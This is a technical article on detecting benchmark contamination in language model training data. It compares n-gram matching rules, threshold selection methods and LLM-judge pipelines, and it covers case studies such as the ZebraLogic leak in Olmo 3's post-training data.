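The weight is the n-gram's inverse document frequency, usually calculated by dividing the total number of items by the number that contain the n-gram, then taking the logarithm. In a reference set of 10,000 items, using base-10 logarithms, an n-gram found in one item would have a weight of 4, and one found in 1,000 items would have a weight of 1. A document that shares only exam boilerplate with a question therefore gets a low overlap.

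The program checks only which n-grams the two texts share, so a document could contain the right n-grams in the wrong order and still match. Ettinger and colleagues consider this possible but have not seen it happen.

If the question's overlap is high enough, decon looks for the answer and the passage nearby. It then combines the overlaps with these default weights.

| Parts of the benchmark item | Question | Answer | Passage |
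|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | | |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | | 0.15 |
| Question, answer and passage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The lens question has an overlap of 1 because the training document contains all 24 of its n-grams. After the question, the training text gives two options, "a convex f 20 c m b concave f 20 cm", and then moves on to another problem. The correct answer, "concave f 10 cm", is missing. If decon gives no credit for the answer, the score is 0.75, just below the threshold of 0.8 listed for the Python version. If it gives credit for the three of the answer's four words that appear, the score is 0.94.

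Each option has its own entry, so if "concave f 20 cm" is one of the benchmark's wrong options, the entry for that option matches completely and scores 1, and decon flags the document. Someone probably did copy the question, but the document doesn't reveal the correct answer, so it may do little to raise a model's score.

A short run of matching words is more likely to be a coincidence than a long one, so Ettinger and colleagues set a stricter standard for flagging short items, though a perfect score always meets it. Their appendix gives a factor that equals 1 for texts of up to 20 tokens and falls linearly to 0.8 at 50 tokens. The printed formula multiplies the overlap by this factor, which would make long texts harder to flag, the opposite of what they intend. The rule makes sense if the factor is the minimum score for counting an item as contaminated. On that reading, the lens question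 and its four-word answer, 32 words in all, need a score of 1 − 0.2 × (32 − 20)/30 = 0.92.

Under this rule, the program would miss the copy that says "kind of mirror", even though only one word of the question has changed. The copy keeps 19 of the 24 n-grams, so with equal weights its overlap is 0.79. Even if the answer matches fully, the total is 0.75 × 0.79 + 0.25 = 0.84, which would be high enough to flag a long item but not this one. Developers can lower the threshold to catch such copies, but this produces more false alarms.

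### Logging the matches

A developer can't judge these settings from the number of flagged documents alone, so the program should save each match with the training text, the benchmark item and the score. decon writes the matches to report files, and its review command can filter them by benchmark or minimum score. The *MiST* team's program saves the n-gram length and threshold it used, a sample of flagged examples and the matching n-grams.

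In the run on the 30-gigabyte dataset, decon found 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents. The largest group, 652 documents, matched SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Matches can outnumber documents because one page may contain several benchmark questions. In *FLUX*, for example, 243 documents matched 517 benchmark items. A single question can also produce several matches when its answer options have separate entries, so the match count is a poor estimate of how many questions have leaked.

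Some teams have people review the doubtful cases. *daVinci-Prover* automatically confirms an ordinary-language match only if the complete problem statement is identical and has at least 12 content tokens. If two problems are merely similar, or only the theorem names match, someone checks them by hand. Manual review protects useful training data, but it is practical only if there are few doubtful cases.

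### What went wrong in the first version of decon

Ettinger and colleagues set decon's scoring by reading many matches themselves. They also had to correct several faults in their first version, including a preprocessing error that kept it from removing SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark. This kind of fault is easy to miss because a benchmark that failed to load properly can produce no matches, just like one that is absent from the data. Developers can test for it by adding a few benchmark items to a training file and checking that the program flags them. decon also has a command for comparing two runs, which would show whether the matches for a benchmark rise sharply after a repair.

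The first version also mishandled DROP, whose items consist of a short question about a much longer passage. The appendix's Eiffel Tower example shows why this format is difficult. The passage has 26 words and the question has seven. Joined into one text, they contain 29 5-grams, 22 of them entirely within the passage. A web page that quoted the passage without the question would match 76% of the item. A page with only the question would match 10%, although it is much better evidence that someone copied the benchmark.

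The repaired version scores the question, answer and passage separately and starts only from matches with the question. If a question is short, with N distinct n-grams and N below 20, decon multiplies the question's usual weight by 0.5 + 0.5 × N/20 and gives the remainder to the answer and passage. The Eiffel Tower question has three 5-grams, so its weight falls from 0.70 to about 0.40. This means the program can still flag an edited copy of a short question if the right answer and passage appear close by. A matching passage alone is not enough for a flag, because it may come from a public source unrelated to the benchmark.

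Multiple-choice benchmarks caused the opposite problem, too many false matches. Many datasets store the correct answer as a letter, A, B, C or D, and the first version searched for that letter. Single letters are common in normalised text. The lens excerpt contains all four, because "a" and "b" label the options, a stray space in "cm" leaves a "c", and the next problem calls a distance "d". The answer would therefore appear to match whichever letter was correct. With decon's default weights, that false match adds 0.25 to the score, so a question would need an overlap of only 73% to reach 0.8.

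Ettinger and colleagues fixed this by searching for the full text of the answer. For the lens question, the program now searches for "concave f 10 cm", which is unlikely to appear near the question by chance. This helps less when the full answer is very short. In decon's guide, one of the options for the MMLU question about square roots is "0", and a page of mathematics will often have a zero near the question.

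## Choosing the match length and the threshold

Every exact-match check needs a rule for how much shared text counts as contamination. Most rules set a match length, n, and a threshold, which is the share of a benchmark item that must match before the check flags it. If n is too small, the check flags items because they contain ordinary phrases, but if n is too large, it misses lightly edited copies.

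The number of matches can depend heavily on the match length. *TinyGSM* (2023) compared its 11 million synthetic mathematics questions with the GSM8K test set after removing punctuation and numbers. Only 22 questions shared a 13-gram with the test set, but about 38,000 shared an 8-gram. Many of the 38,000 are probably false positives, because school word problems use the same stock phrases and look even more alike without their numbers.

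Long n-grams miss edited copies because each changed word alters up to n of them. If someone changes every tenth word of a question, the unchanged runs are nine words long, so each contains two 8-grams but no 13-gram. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives this sensitivity to small differences as the main drawback of n-gram checks.

### The published rules

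OpenAI used 13-word runs to filter GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of the overlaps in place. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes the second rule OpenAI used to measure what remained. An item was "dirty" if it shared a run of N words with any training document. For each benchmark, N was the 5th-percentile item length in words, so about 95% of items were at least that long, with a minimum of 8 for ordinary tasks and a maximum of 13. N was 8 for PIQA, 11 for the easy half of the science test ARC, and 13 for DROP.

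For GPT-4, OpenAI switched to matching characters. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the developers removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character substrings from each item, and flagged the item if any of them occurred in a training document. Fifty characters without spaces is roughly ten English words. The check covered the question or passage but not the answer.

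Other developers required a larger share of the item to match. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these rules. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta scored each item by the percentage of its tokens that belonged to a run of more than 10 tokens shared with the training data. A run could include up to four mismatched tokens. Items below 20% were "clean" and items at 80% or above were "dirty". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) later applied the same two cut-offs to the share of an item's 50-character substrings found in a corpus, and called the items in between "suspicious".

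For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that were part of any 8-gram also found in the training data, and chose a separate threshold for each benchmark.

### One edited question under four rules

These rules can give different results for the same copy. GSM8K contains a 50-word problem about how many wheels a boy called Henry will have left after assembling toy cars and motorcycles. Suppose a website copies the problem but changes "Henry" to "Maria" and "he" to "she". Each occurs twice, so four words change, leaving intact runs of 11, 7, 20 and 8 words. The table treats each word as one token.

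| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | The 20-word run contains eight 13-grams | Dirty |
| GPT-4 | About a quarter of the 50-character substrings match | Flagged in nearly 60% of random draws |
| PaLM | 18 of 43 8-grams match (42%) | Clean |
| Llama 2, no mismatches allowed | 31 of 50 words are in runs of more than 10 (62%) | Neither clean nor dirty |
| Llama 2, four mismatches allowed | At least 46 of 50 words match (92%) | Dirty |

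Under the Llama 3 rule, 39 of the 50 words (78%) lie in a shared 8-gram, and whether the item counts as contaminated depends on the threshold for GSM8K.

The copy keeps every number, so a model that had memorised Maria's problem could answer Henry's. PaLM's rule misses the copy because the four changed words break 25 of the 43 8-grams. But GPT-3's rule would flag a page that merely shared one long stock sentence with a question, and PaLM's would not. Jiang and colleagues found PaLM's rule so strict that it would have removed very few documents from their corpus, and left it out of their filtering experiments.

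### Estimated performance gain as a yardstick

Researchers can't count each rule's mistakes because nobody has a list of the items that are truly contaminated. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) instead judges a rule by its effect on scores. Its method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), uses the estimated performance gain, which is the score on all items minus the score on the clean subset.

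If a model has benefited from seeing some items, it should do better on those than on the rest. When a rule flags exactly those items, the remaining clean subset has a lower score, so the gain is large. Any that the rule misses stay in the clean subset and inflate its score.

To allow for chance, the researchers divide the gain by its approximate standard error:

z = gain / (σ/√N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the full benchmark and N is the number of items in the clean subset. The next table applies both measures to the earlier example of a 1,000-item benchmark, where the model has seen 100 items and gets 95% of those right, against 60% of the others.

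| Items the rule flags | Clean subset | Clean score | Gain | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 seen items | 900 | 60.0% | 3.5 points | 2.2 |
| 50 of the seen items | 950 | 61.8% | 1.7 points | 1.1 |
| All 100 seen items and 400 unseen ones | 500 | 60.0% | 3.5 points | 1.6 |

Missing half of the seen items halves the gain. Flagging 400 unseen items of average difficulty doesn't change the gain, but it shrinks the clean subset and so makes the gain less certain. The more precise rule therefore still has the higher z-score.

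The gain also includes any difference in difficulty between the flagged items and the rest. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the others. Seeing a question in training is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the flagged questions were probably harder.

### What the ConTAM study found

Singh and colleagues tested four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four of the models came from Meta's Llama 1 family and had 7 to 65 billion parameters. The other three came from the open Pythia family and had 1.4 to 12 billion. The researchers searched each family's own training corpus. Every rule scores an item between 0 and 1, and the item counts as contaminated if its score exceeds the threshold.

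The table shows each rule's score for the Maria copy with n = 8 and no mismatches allowed. The last column shows how many of the 91 model-benchmark pairs had a statistically significant gain under each rule.

| Rule | What it measures | Maria copy | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGRAM-MATCH, from PaLM | Share of the item's n-grams found | 0.42 | 37 |
| TOKEN-MATCH, based on GPT-3 | Share of tokens in any shared n-gram | 0.78 | 36 |
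| TOKEN-EXTEND, from Llama 2 | Share of tokens in any shared run, which may continue past mismatches | 0.78 | 33 |
| LONGEST-MATCH, new | Share of tokens in the single longest shared run | 0.40 | 54 |

Only LONGEST-MATCH detected significant gains on GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP. It counts only the longest match, while the other three rules add up matches from anywhere in the corpus, so a few stock phrases in unrelated documents can give a long word problem a high score.

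It did less well on HellaSwag and PIQA. Models answer these tests by rating how probable each option is, and the researchers suspect that even unrelated fragments of the right option can raise its rating. They doubt that such fragments should count as contamination.

With the best rule and threshold for each benchmark, the estimated gains from contamination for the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 model were 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models' gains were roughly 2 to 8 points. On three benchmarks, no rule showed a significant gain, although up to about half of the items in two of them had some overlap. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too much of it.

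The study's clearest recommendation is to use short matches. The researchers tried runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, and on almost every benchmark, values above 8 mainly added false negatives. For the largest Llama 1 model on PIQA, NGRAM-MATCH found some overlap in 67.9% of items at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10. The maximum gain was higher at n = 8 than at the longer lengths, where it was about 4 points, so the model did unusually well on the extra items matched at n = 8.

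These lengths are in tokens, whereas GPT-3's were in words. Eight tokens is about 32 characters, or six English words, so even the shortest n in GPT-3's rule for ordinary tasks was longer than the best length here. Eight was also the shortest length that Singh and colleagues tried, so a shorter one might do better. decon starts from five tokens but then requires most of the question to match.

PIQA may not be the best example, though. GPT-3 also scored 3 points lower on the clean part of PIQA, but its developers saw a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. They suspected that PIQA's writers had copied the easier items from web pages. If so, some of the extra items at n = 8 are simply easy. Singh and colleagues saw similar trends on most of the other benchmarks, so the case for short runs doesn't rest on PIQA alone.

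Allowing up to five mismatched tokens hardly changed how TOKEN-EXTEND ranked items, perhaps because the method allows only replaced tokens, not added or missing ones. Ignoring matches that occurred only once in the corpus made the results worse, so rare matches are worth counting.

### Setting the threshold for each model and benchmark

The best thresholds in the study were far below PaLM's 70% and Llama 2's 80%. For the largest Llama 1 model with LONGEST-MATCH, they were 0.05 on Big Bench Hard, 0.08 on MMLU, 0.11 on GSM8K and 0.22 on MATH. The best threshold varied little between models on the same benchmark (standard deviation 0.02) and more between benchmarks (0.1).

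Singh and colleagues look for a threshold by starting at 1, where every item counts as clean, and lowering it step by step. They plot the estimated gain against the share of the benchmark flagged. While the curve rises, the newly flagged items are ones on which the model did well. When it falls, the rule has begun to add false positives. They choose the threshold with the highest z-score and use the plot to check that it isn't a fluke. This takes little computing, because the search results and the model's answers already exist.

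MMLU's threshold of 0.08 has no effect on items of fewer than 100 tokens. The shortest match that the rule can find is 8 tokens, which is more than 8% of such an item, so any match flags it. In longer items, the threshold can filter out short matches.

The best threshold can also depend on the model. Henry's problem has a score of 0.115 in the Llama 1 corpus, where the longest match was a phrase about "cars and 73 motorcycles". The thresholds for GSM8K were 0.12 for the two smaller Llama models, 0.10 for the 33-billion-parameter model and 0.11 for the largest, so the problem counts as clean for the smaller two and contaminated for the larger two. Only the larger two solved it. Singh and colleagues think larger models can use fragments that don't help smaller ones. But larger models are also better at arithmetic, and a single phrase about motorcycles reveals very little of the solution. The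 researchers also warn against drawing conclusions from single items.

They recommend that developers who can run only one rule use LONGEST-MATCH, with a threshold chosen for each benchmark. They also ask developers to publish the threshold, the percentage of items flagged and the estimated gain, and to read some of the flagged items if possible.

Their reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because they picked the rule and threshold with the strongest result for each benchmark, and the strongest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. They also never retrained a model without the flagged text, so the gains are correlations. If a model was trained on a lot of matching text and gains nothing, the method counts the matches as false positives. This happened with the Pythia models on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, where the loosest settings flagged up to about 90% of items, but those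 models may have been too weak to benefit from real copies.

A gain near zero doesn't prove that contamination had no effect, either. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on data that included every SQuAD test question with its answer. They then sorted the questions with Llama 2's method, apparently without counting the planted copies, since the overlap figures are the same as for an uncontaminated model. The model scored almost the same on the "dirty" questions (10.2) as on the "clean" ones (9.9) because it had seen all of them. But the contamination had raised the average score on the full test from 9.1 to 11.5.

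### Why clean items get flagged

Reading benchmarks produce the most false positives, because their passages often come from public web pages. GPT-3's rule flagged more than 90% of the items in DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC. In every overlap the developers inspected by hand, the training data contained the passage but not its questions and answers. The model scored 37.0 on the flagged DROP items and 29.5 on the few unflagged ones. The developers think this gap is more likely due to a difference in the kind of question than to contamination.

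Exams for public jobs cause similar trouble because they quote the law and contain the names of laws, public plans and government offices, which also appear on many official websites. Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) checked 16,774 questions from such exams in *Latxa*, a report on language models for Basque. After removing common words, they found 9-word matches for 7.1% of the questions that were long enough to have one, and 15-word matches for 0.1%. When they read the matches, they found no questions copied along with their answers.

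Exam instructions and stock phrases are another common cause of meaningless matches. In GSM8K, Singh and colleagues found matches such as "a mosaic with chips of". Translation tests can match the corpus in only one language. GPT-3's rule flagged 25% of a German–English test, mostly because the corpus contained news reports of the same events. None of the flagged items the developers inspected appeared in the corpus with its translation.

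Normalisation can also create false positives. One of GPT-3's tests asked the model to remove stray symbols from inside a word. The check ignored symbols, so it treated each puzzle as identical to its solution and flagged 86% of the items.

### How to reduce false positives

*MixtureVitae* removes n-grams from its search list if they also occur in the benchmark's training split. This gets rid of stock phrases, but the wording of a law that only one test question quotes stays on the list. *MixtureVitae* also filters out exam boilerplate with hand-written patterns, and flags a document only if it contains at least three different 13-grams from the list and these make up at least 0.1% of all its 13-grams.

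The last condition can make the check miss real copies in long documents. After common words are removed, the lens question from the previous section has four 13-grams. Those four make up less than 0.1% of a document with more than 4,000 different 13-grams, so the check would not flag a long collection of physics problems that included the whole question.

Even with these filters, the check found HumanEval matches in 341,554 documents, an average of more than 2,000 for each of the benchmark's 164 problems. The developers attribute this mostly to common pieces of code. MBPP had almost as many matches, and removing the matched problems left their model's score on it unchanged at 0.38, which fits that explanation.

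Another approach is to ignore n-grams that are frequent in the training corpus. For GPT-3, OpenAI skipped any 13-gram that matched more than 10 training documents, because most of these were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. Such a limit, which Idahl and colleagues also used, would exempt the quoted laws but could also exempt widely copied benchmark questions. It would be safer for someone to read the frequent matches before exempting them, which is practical because one decision covers every document that contains the phrase.

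decon's weighting by rarity plays down common phrases without discarding them. But it measures rarity among the benchmark items, so a law that appears in a single exam question keeps its full weight, however many websites quote it. A developer could lower the weight of n-grams that are common in either collection, although this again risks hiding widely copied questions.

None of these filters can determine whether the matching text reveals an answer, so someone has to read a sample. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that also finds near matches. Exact matching had flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark problems, and the tool flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and sorted them into problems with the same meaning, problems that only shared a template, and false positives. A developer could sort exact matches the same way, adding a group for passages that appear without their questions.

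### Short questions and long passages

No single setting suits every benchmark, because items differ widely in length. Etxaniz and colleagues checked several Basque language exams, and in one of them half of the questions have four words or fewer after common words are removed. In a Basque reading test, a quarter of the items have at least 578 words. A 13-gram rule cannot flag a four-word question, but a four-word rule would flag almost any long passage, because ordinary text is full of common four-word phrases.

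A percentage threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 20%, a 20-word question needs only four matching words, which could easily occur by chance, while a 600-word passage needs 120, which could not. Joining a question to its passage makes this worse because most of the item is then the passage, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

For this reason, Etxaniz and colleagues set no cut-off and instead reported the share of items that matched at several lengths, which they chose to fit each benchmark. For automatic removal, which requires a definite answer, developers can score the question and the passage separately, as decon does, and use a stricter standard for short questions.

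### Why contamination rates don't compare

Two developers can correctly report very different rates for the same benchmark. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google model, follows GPT-3's method closely but applies it to a different corpus.

| Benchmark | Flagged for GPT-3 | Flagged for GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60% | 92% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 20% | 96% |
| RTE | 8% | 55% |

BoolQ tests reading, and the other two test whether one statement follows from another. GLaM's corpus may contain more real copies, but stock phrases are also more likely to match in a larger corpus. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), whose corpus was almost five times the size of GPT-3's, warns of extra false positives for this reason.

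Changing the match rule can affect measured contamination as much as changing the corpus. OpenAI reported that about 93% of DROP was contaminated for GPT-3 and about 21% for GPT-4. GPT-4's data is unlikely to have contained so many fewer of the passages. OpenAI had changed the match rule between the two checks. It also doesn't say whether the GPT-4 check searched for DROP's passages or its questions, and that choice alone could explain most of the difference. *Infini-gram mini* searches for the passages in reading benchmarks, so it counts the same kind of match as contamination that GPT-3's developers dismissed as background information.

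Changing only the threshold can change the contamination rate for a single model. In figures that Singh and colleagues collected for Llama 2, between 8% and 11% of items on HellaSwag and MMLU counted as contaminated at a threshold of 80%, and between 15% and 26% at 20%. To compare how much of a benchmark two corpora contain, a developer has to run the same check on both. The developer also has to read a sample of the matches from each, because a larger corpus produces more chance matches.

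## Checking a post-training set

A post-training set usually has a few million examples at most, so an exact-match check takes minutes. In the example run on decon's repository page, the program checked 5,162,084 web documents in 176 seconds, or 34 microseconds per document. At that rate, a million training examples take about 34 seconds, less than the 39 seconds the program needed to build its index of benchmark items.

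The rate comes from one web dataset on unspecified hardware, so it is only a rough guide. Documents in that dataset averaged about 6 kilobytes, and post-training examples can be much longer because many contain whole conversations or long chains of reasoning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained an open model on 9.01 million instruction examples, which averaged roughly 20 kilobytes and totaled 44.5 billion tokens. Decon would need about 5 minutes to check this set if its running time depends on the number of examples, or about 17 minutes if it depends on the amount of text. Either is trivial compared with the training itself, which used 512 GPUs and went through the data three times.

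The check takes so little compute that developers can repeat it whenever the data changes. The Amazon team checked its instruction examples and then repeated the procedure each time it assembled a set of reinforcement learning prompts.

A small set also produces few enough matches for people to investigate the odd ones. In the Amazon data, 11,874 examples matched SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes bugs in real software. All of them were traced to a single benchmark task containing generic code for pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. The team judged the matches harmless and kept the examples. For Olmo 3's post-training data, Ettinger and colleagues decided by manual inspection which stock phrases to ignore for each benchmark. They also ignored n-grams consisting mostly of single-character tokens, which are usually mathematical symbols.

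Post-training sets are also small enough to check with slower methods that compare meaning. These methods use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 GPUs. The post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, is only 4.4 gigabytes and would take about 50 minutes at the same rate. The researchers embedded all of it, but only a 1% sample of the pre-training data.

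### NVIDIA's shortlist and judge

For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA used a four-stage pipeline that combines n-grams, embeddings and a language model. It first reduces each training sample to its problem statement (the user's message in an instruction example, or the prompt in a reinforcement learning task) and removes any recurring template text.

The pipeline then gives each pair of a sample and a benchmark question two scores. The verbatim score is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word n-grams that appear in the sample, so a copy inside a long prompt scores as high as a copy on its own. The semantic score is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, with a maximum of 1. A single embedding of a long prompt would mix a copied question with the text around it, so the pipeline splits both texts into overlapping windows of about 500 characters and takes the highest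 similarity between a window from the sample and a window from the question.

For each benchmark question, the pipeline shortlists the 20 samples with the best combined score, plus the top two by verbatim score and the top two by semantic score. A question-sample pair goes on to the next stage only if its verbatim score is at least 0.5 or its semantic score is at least 0.75.

There, a language model reads both texts and chooses one of six labels. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Four of the labels count as contamination:

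- The sample is a direct copy of the question, perhaps with minor edits.
- It is a paraphrase of the same problem.
- Solving it yields the benchmark's answer, for instance as an intermediate step.
- It requires the same method and differs only in surface details or numbers.

The other two labels mark pairs that share only a topic or format and pairs that are unrelated. The judge also rates, from 0 to 4, how unfair an advantage the sample would give. In the last stage, the pipeline removes any sample with a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

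The label for shared methods is the most debatable, because a problem that uses a benchmark item's method with different numbers could also be ordinary textbook practice. The judge's severity rating therefore determines whether the developer loses a useful exercise.

### Why the judge sees only a shortlist

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which implies a total of about 23 million samples. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of them, which implies about 30,000 questions. Comparing every sample with every question would mean about 700 billion pairs. Even if each pair took only 500 tokens, including the instructions, the judge would have to process 350 trillion tokens, more than 20 times the pre-training data of the largest K2-Horizon model.

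The two scores avoid most of this work. An index finds shared n-grams without comparing every pair of texts. Embeddings need a model too, but the model processes each text only once, and comparing the resulting lists of numbers takes simple arithmetic.

If each question gets one shortlist for the whole dataset, the judge evaluates at most 24 pairs per question, or about 720,000 in total. The results imply a total of at least roughly 690,000, because each removed sample had at least one severe match and about 3% of the judged pairs were severe. That is about one in a million possible pairs.

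The shortlist also limits what the pipeline can find. A contaminated sample that isn't shortlisted always stays in the data, even if the judge would easily have identified the match. If a hundred samples contained the same benchmark question, at most 24 would be shortlisted and the rest would stay. A developer could avoid this by removing the first batch and repeating the search until it finds nothing new.

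### What the pipeline found

Of the removed samples, 14,793 were instruction examples and 5,878 were reinforcement learning prompts. NVIDIA had checked the data against 30 benchmarks and found matches for 22. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 1,254 questions had a match, about a tenth of the total. A quarter of the MATH-500 problems had a match, even though fewer than one in a thousand training samples was contaminated. The eight benchmarks without matches were mostly recent ones that test agents or expert knowledge.

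Some of the removed samples shared almost no n-grams with the benchmark. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and some asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction itself. Other samples matched the benchmark nearly word for word. Tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a command line, appeared in reinforcement learning prompts with different file paths and some added set-up instructions.

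NVIDIA tested the pipeline on questions it had altered itself, so that it would know which samples were contaminated. It took every question from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and changed each in 13 ways at up to four strengths. It then mixed the altered questions with unaltered ones from other benchmarks in the same field. The table shows the percentage of altered questions that at least one of the three methods (verbatim score, semantic score or judge) matched to the right original.

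| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translated | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Cut down to its ending | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| Made more general | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words removed | 67.1 | 55.3 |

The verbatim score alone flagged about a quarter of the altered questions. The semantic score flagged 61% for Terminal-Bench and 47% for GPQA, with a cut-off strict enough to flag no clean questions. The judge flagged 87.5% for Terminal-Bench and 79.1% for GPQA, and wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 clean questions.

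The share found in real data could be higher, because some of the altered questions counted as misses had lost so much text that they no longer identified the original. It could also be lower, because a contaminated sample in real data is ranked against millions of others for the shortlist, compared with about 5,000 in the Terminal-Bench test and 22,000 in the GPQA test. The clean questions were also easier to tell apart from contaminated ones than some real training data, which can include practice problems modelled on the benchmark.

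When contamination is this rare, a check with a small false-positive rate can discard far more clean data than contaminated data. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes training data for reasoning models, uses a check that takes less compute. It flags a sample if the text is at least 75% similar to a benchmark question, character by character, or if the two share a 13-gram. In a test with 3,092 contaminated and 3,000 clean samples, it discarded 1.4% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would discard about 320,000 clean samples from a set the size of NVIDIA's, more than 15 for every sample that NVIDIA removed. The real number would probably be lower, because most training samples look nothing like a test question.

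### Amazon's check by hand

Chang and colleagues had people judge the difficult cases. For ten benchmarks, mostly of agents and instruction following, their program took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each item and dropped any training example that contained at least half of them. It searched the whole conversation, including model responses and tool output. NVIDIA's pipeline checks only the problem statement, so it would miss a benchmark question that appears in a response.

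This removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0. All 3,321 came from one synthetic dataset of command-line tasks. The Amazon team built its mix entirely from public datasets, 17 in total, so anyone else who trains on the synthetic one without checking it will train on the same matching examples.

The team searched more thoroughly for items from benchmarks of mathematics and scientific knowledge, which it considers the most prone to leaks. It looked up every 8-word phrase and also used embeddings to find similar examples, then read every example with a high similarity score. The phrase search found 26 contaminated pairs, and the manual review confirmed another 42. Most of the 68 were problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, copied word for word or with slight changes in format. Those changes may be why the phrase search missed so many.

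These pairs involved only 58 training examples, but the team removed 658 to include borderline cases. Removing 600 possibly clean examples barely shrinks a set of 9 million, so it makes sense to be strict. Manual review was feasible because these benchmarks have only a few hundred problems in total. For NVIDIA's 30,000 questions, people would have had to read hundreds of thousands of pairs.

In total, the Amazon team removed 4,187 examples, or 0.05% of its data. NVIDIA's share was about twice as high, but NVIDIA used different benchmarks and a broader definition of contamination, so the figures can't show whose data was cleaner.

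### Why post-training data needs the check most

A model sees leaked post-training data late in training, and it may see the same question many times. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues kept up to 16 copies of many mathematics and programming prompts, each with a different solution, and trained on the data twice. A benchmark question among those prompts could appear 32 times. In the pre-training experiments by Bordt and colleagues, 32 copies raised accuracy on leaked multiple-choice questions by about 40 points. Those models were much smaller and saw identical copies, so the effect on Olmo 3 Think could be quite different.

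In reinforcement learning, the model tries the same problem repeatedly. NVIDIA's model made 16 attempts at each prompt. A leaked benchmark problem can matter even if the prompt doesn't contain the solution, because the reward steers the model towards the correct answer. The reward can only do this if some attempts succeed, so a leaked problem that is far too hard for the model may have no effect.

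Post-training data also resembles benchmarks more closely than ordinary web text does. Reinforcement learning often needs problems whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks contain many of them. Olmo 3's training prompts include at least 15,000 from the training split of OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark on which the developers also report scores. They took some of the constraints in its instruction-following data from IFEval, another benchmark they report. The K2 Team scanned all its training data for *K2-Horizon* and found the highest contamination rate, 0.026% of documents, in the instruction examples for reasoning.

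Training data can include the same kinds of task as a benchmark without including its test items. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think improved by 12 points on IFEval and by 13 on IFBench, a similar test that the developers treat as unseen. The similar gains suggest that the model was learning to follow instructions in general. But developers who collect this much benchmark-like material can easily collect test items too.

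### The ZebraLogic leak

This happened with ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which clues determine how to fill in a grid. While looking for reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data, Spiesberger and colleagues noticed exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. They found at least 49.5% of the test set there, and at least 70% of the puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. The true figures could be higher, because the researchers checked only the ten most similar training examples for each puzzle. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

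Ettinger and colleagues describe a contamination filter that covered all three stages of post-training: instruction tuning, preference tuning (in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses) and reinforcement learning. The filter removed training examples that contained at least half of a test item's 8-grams. An exact copy of a test item contains all of its 8-grams, so the match length and threshold can't explain the failure.

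The cause is unclear. The puzzles may have been missing from the reference set, because ZebraLogic was new to the team's benchmarks and the filtering tool came from an earlier project. Someone may have added the data after the check. The rule for ignoring stock phrases could also have exempted some matches, because logic puzzles share a lot of their wording. None of the datasets listed for this stage is ZebraLogic itself, so the puzzles probably came in as part of another collection whose name would not have revealed them.

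The effect on the score is also uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the test puzzles probably caused the increase. If the whole increase came from the copied half of the puzzles, accuracy on that half rose by about 9 points. But the same stage raised the model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 79.6% to 87.3%, so some of the ZebraLogic gain may reflect better reasoning. Preference tuning had already raised the ZebraLogic score by more than 10 points, and the researchers found no copies in the data for that stage.

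The model had certainly not memorised all the answers. When the researchers later finetuned it on 500 of the puzzles with worked solutions, its accuracy on them rose from about 37% to 48%. A better test of the original leak would compare the model's progress on copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size, since larger, harder puzzles were more likely to have leaked.

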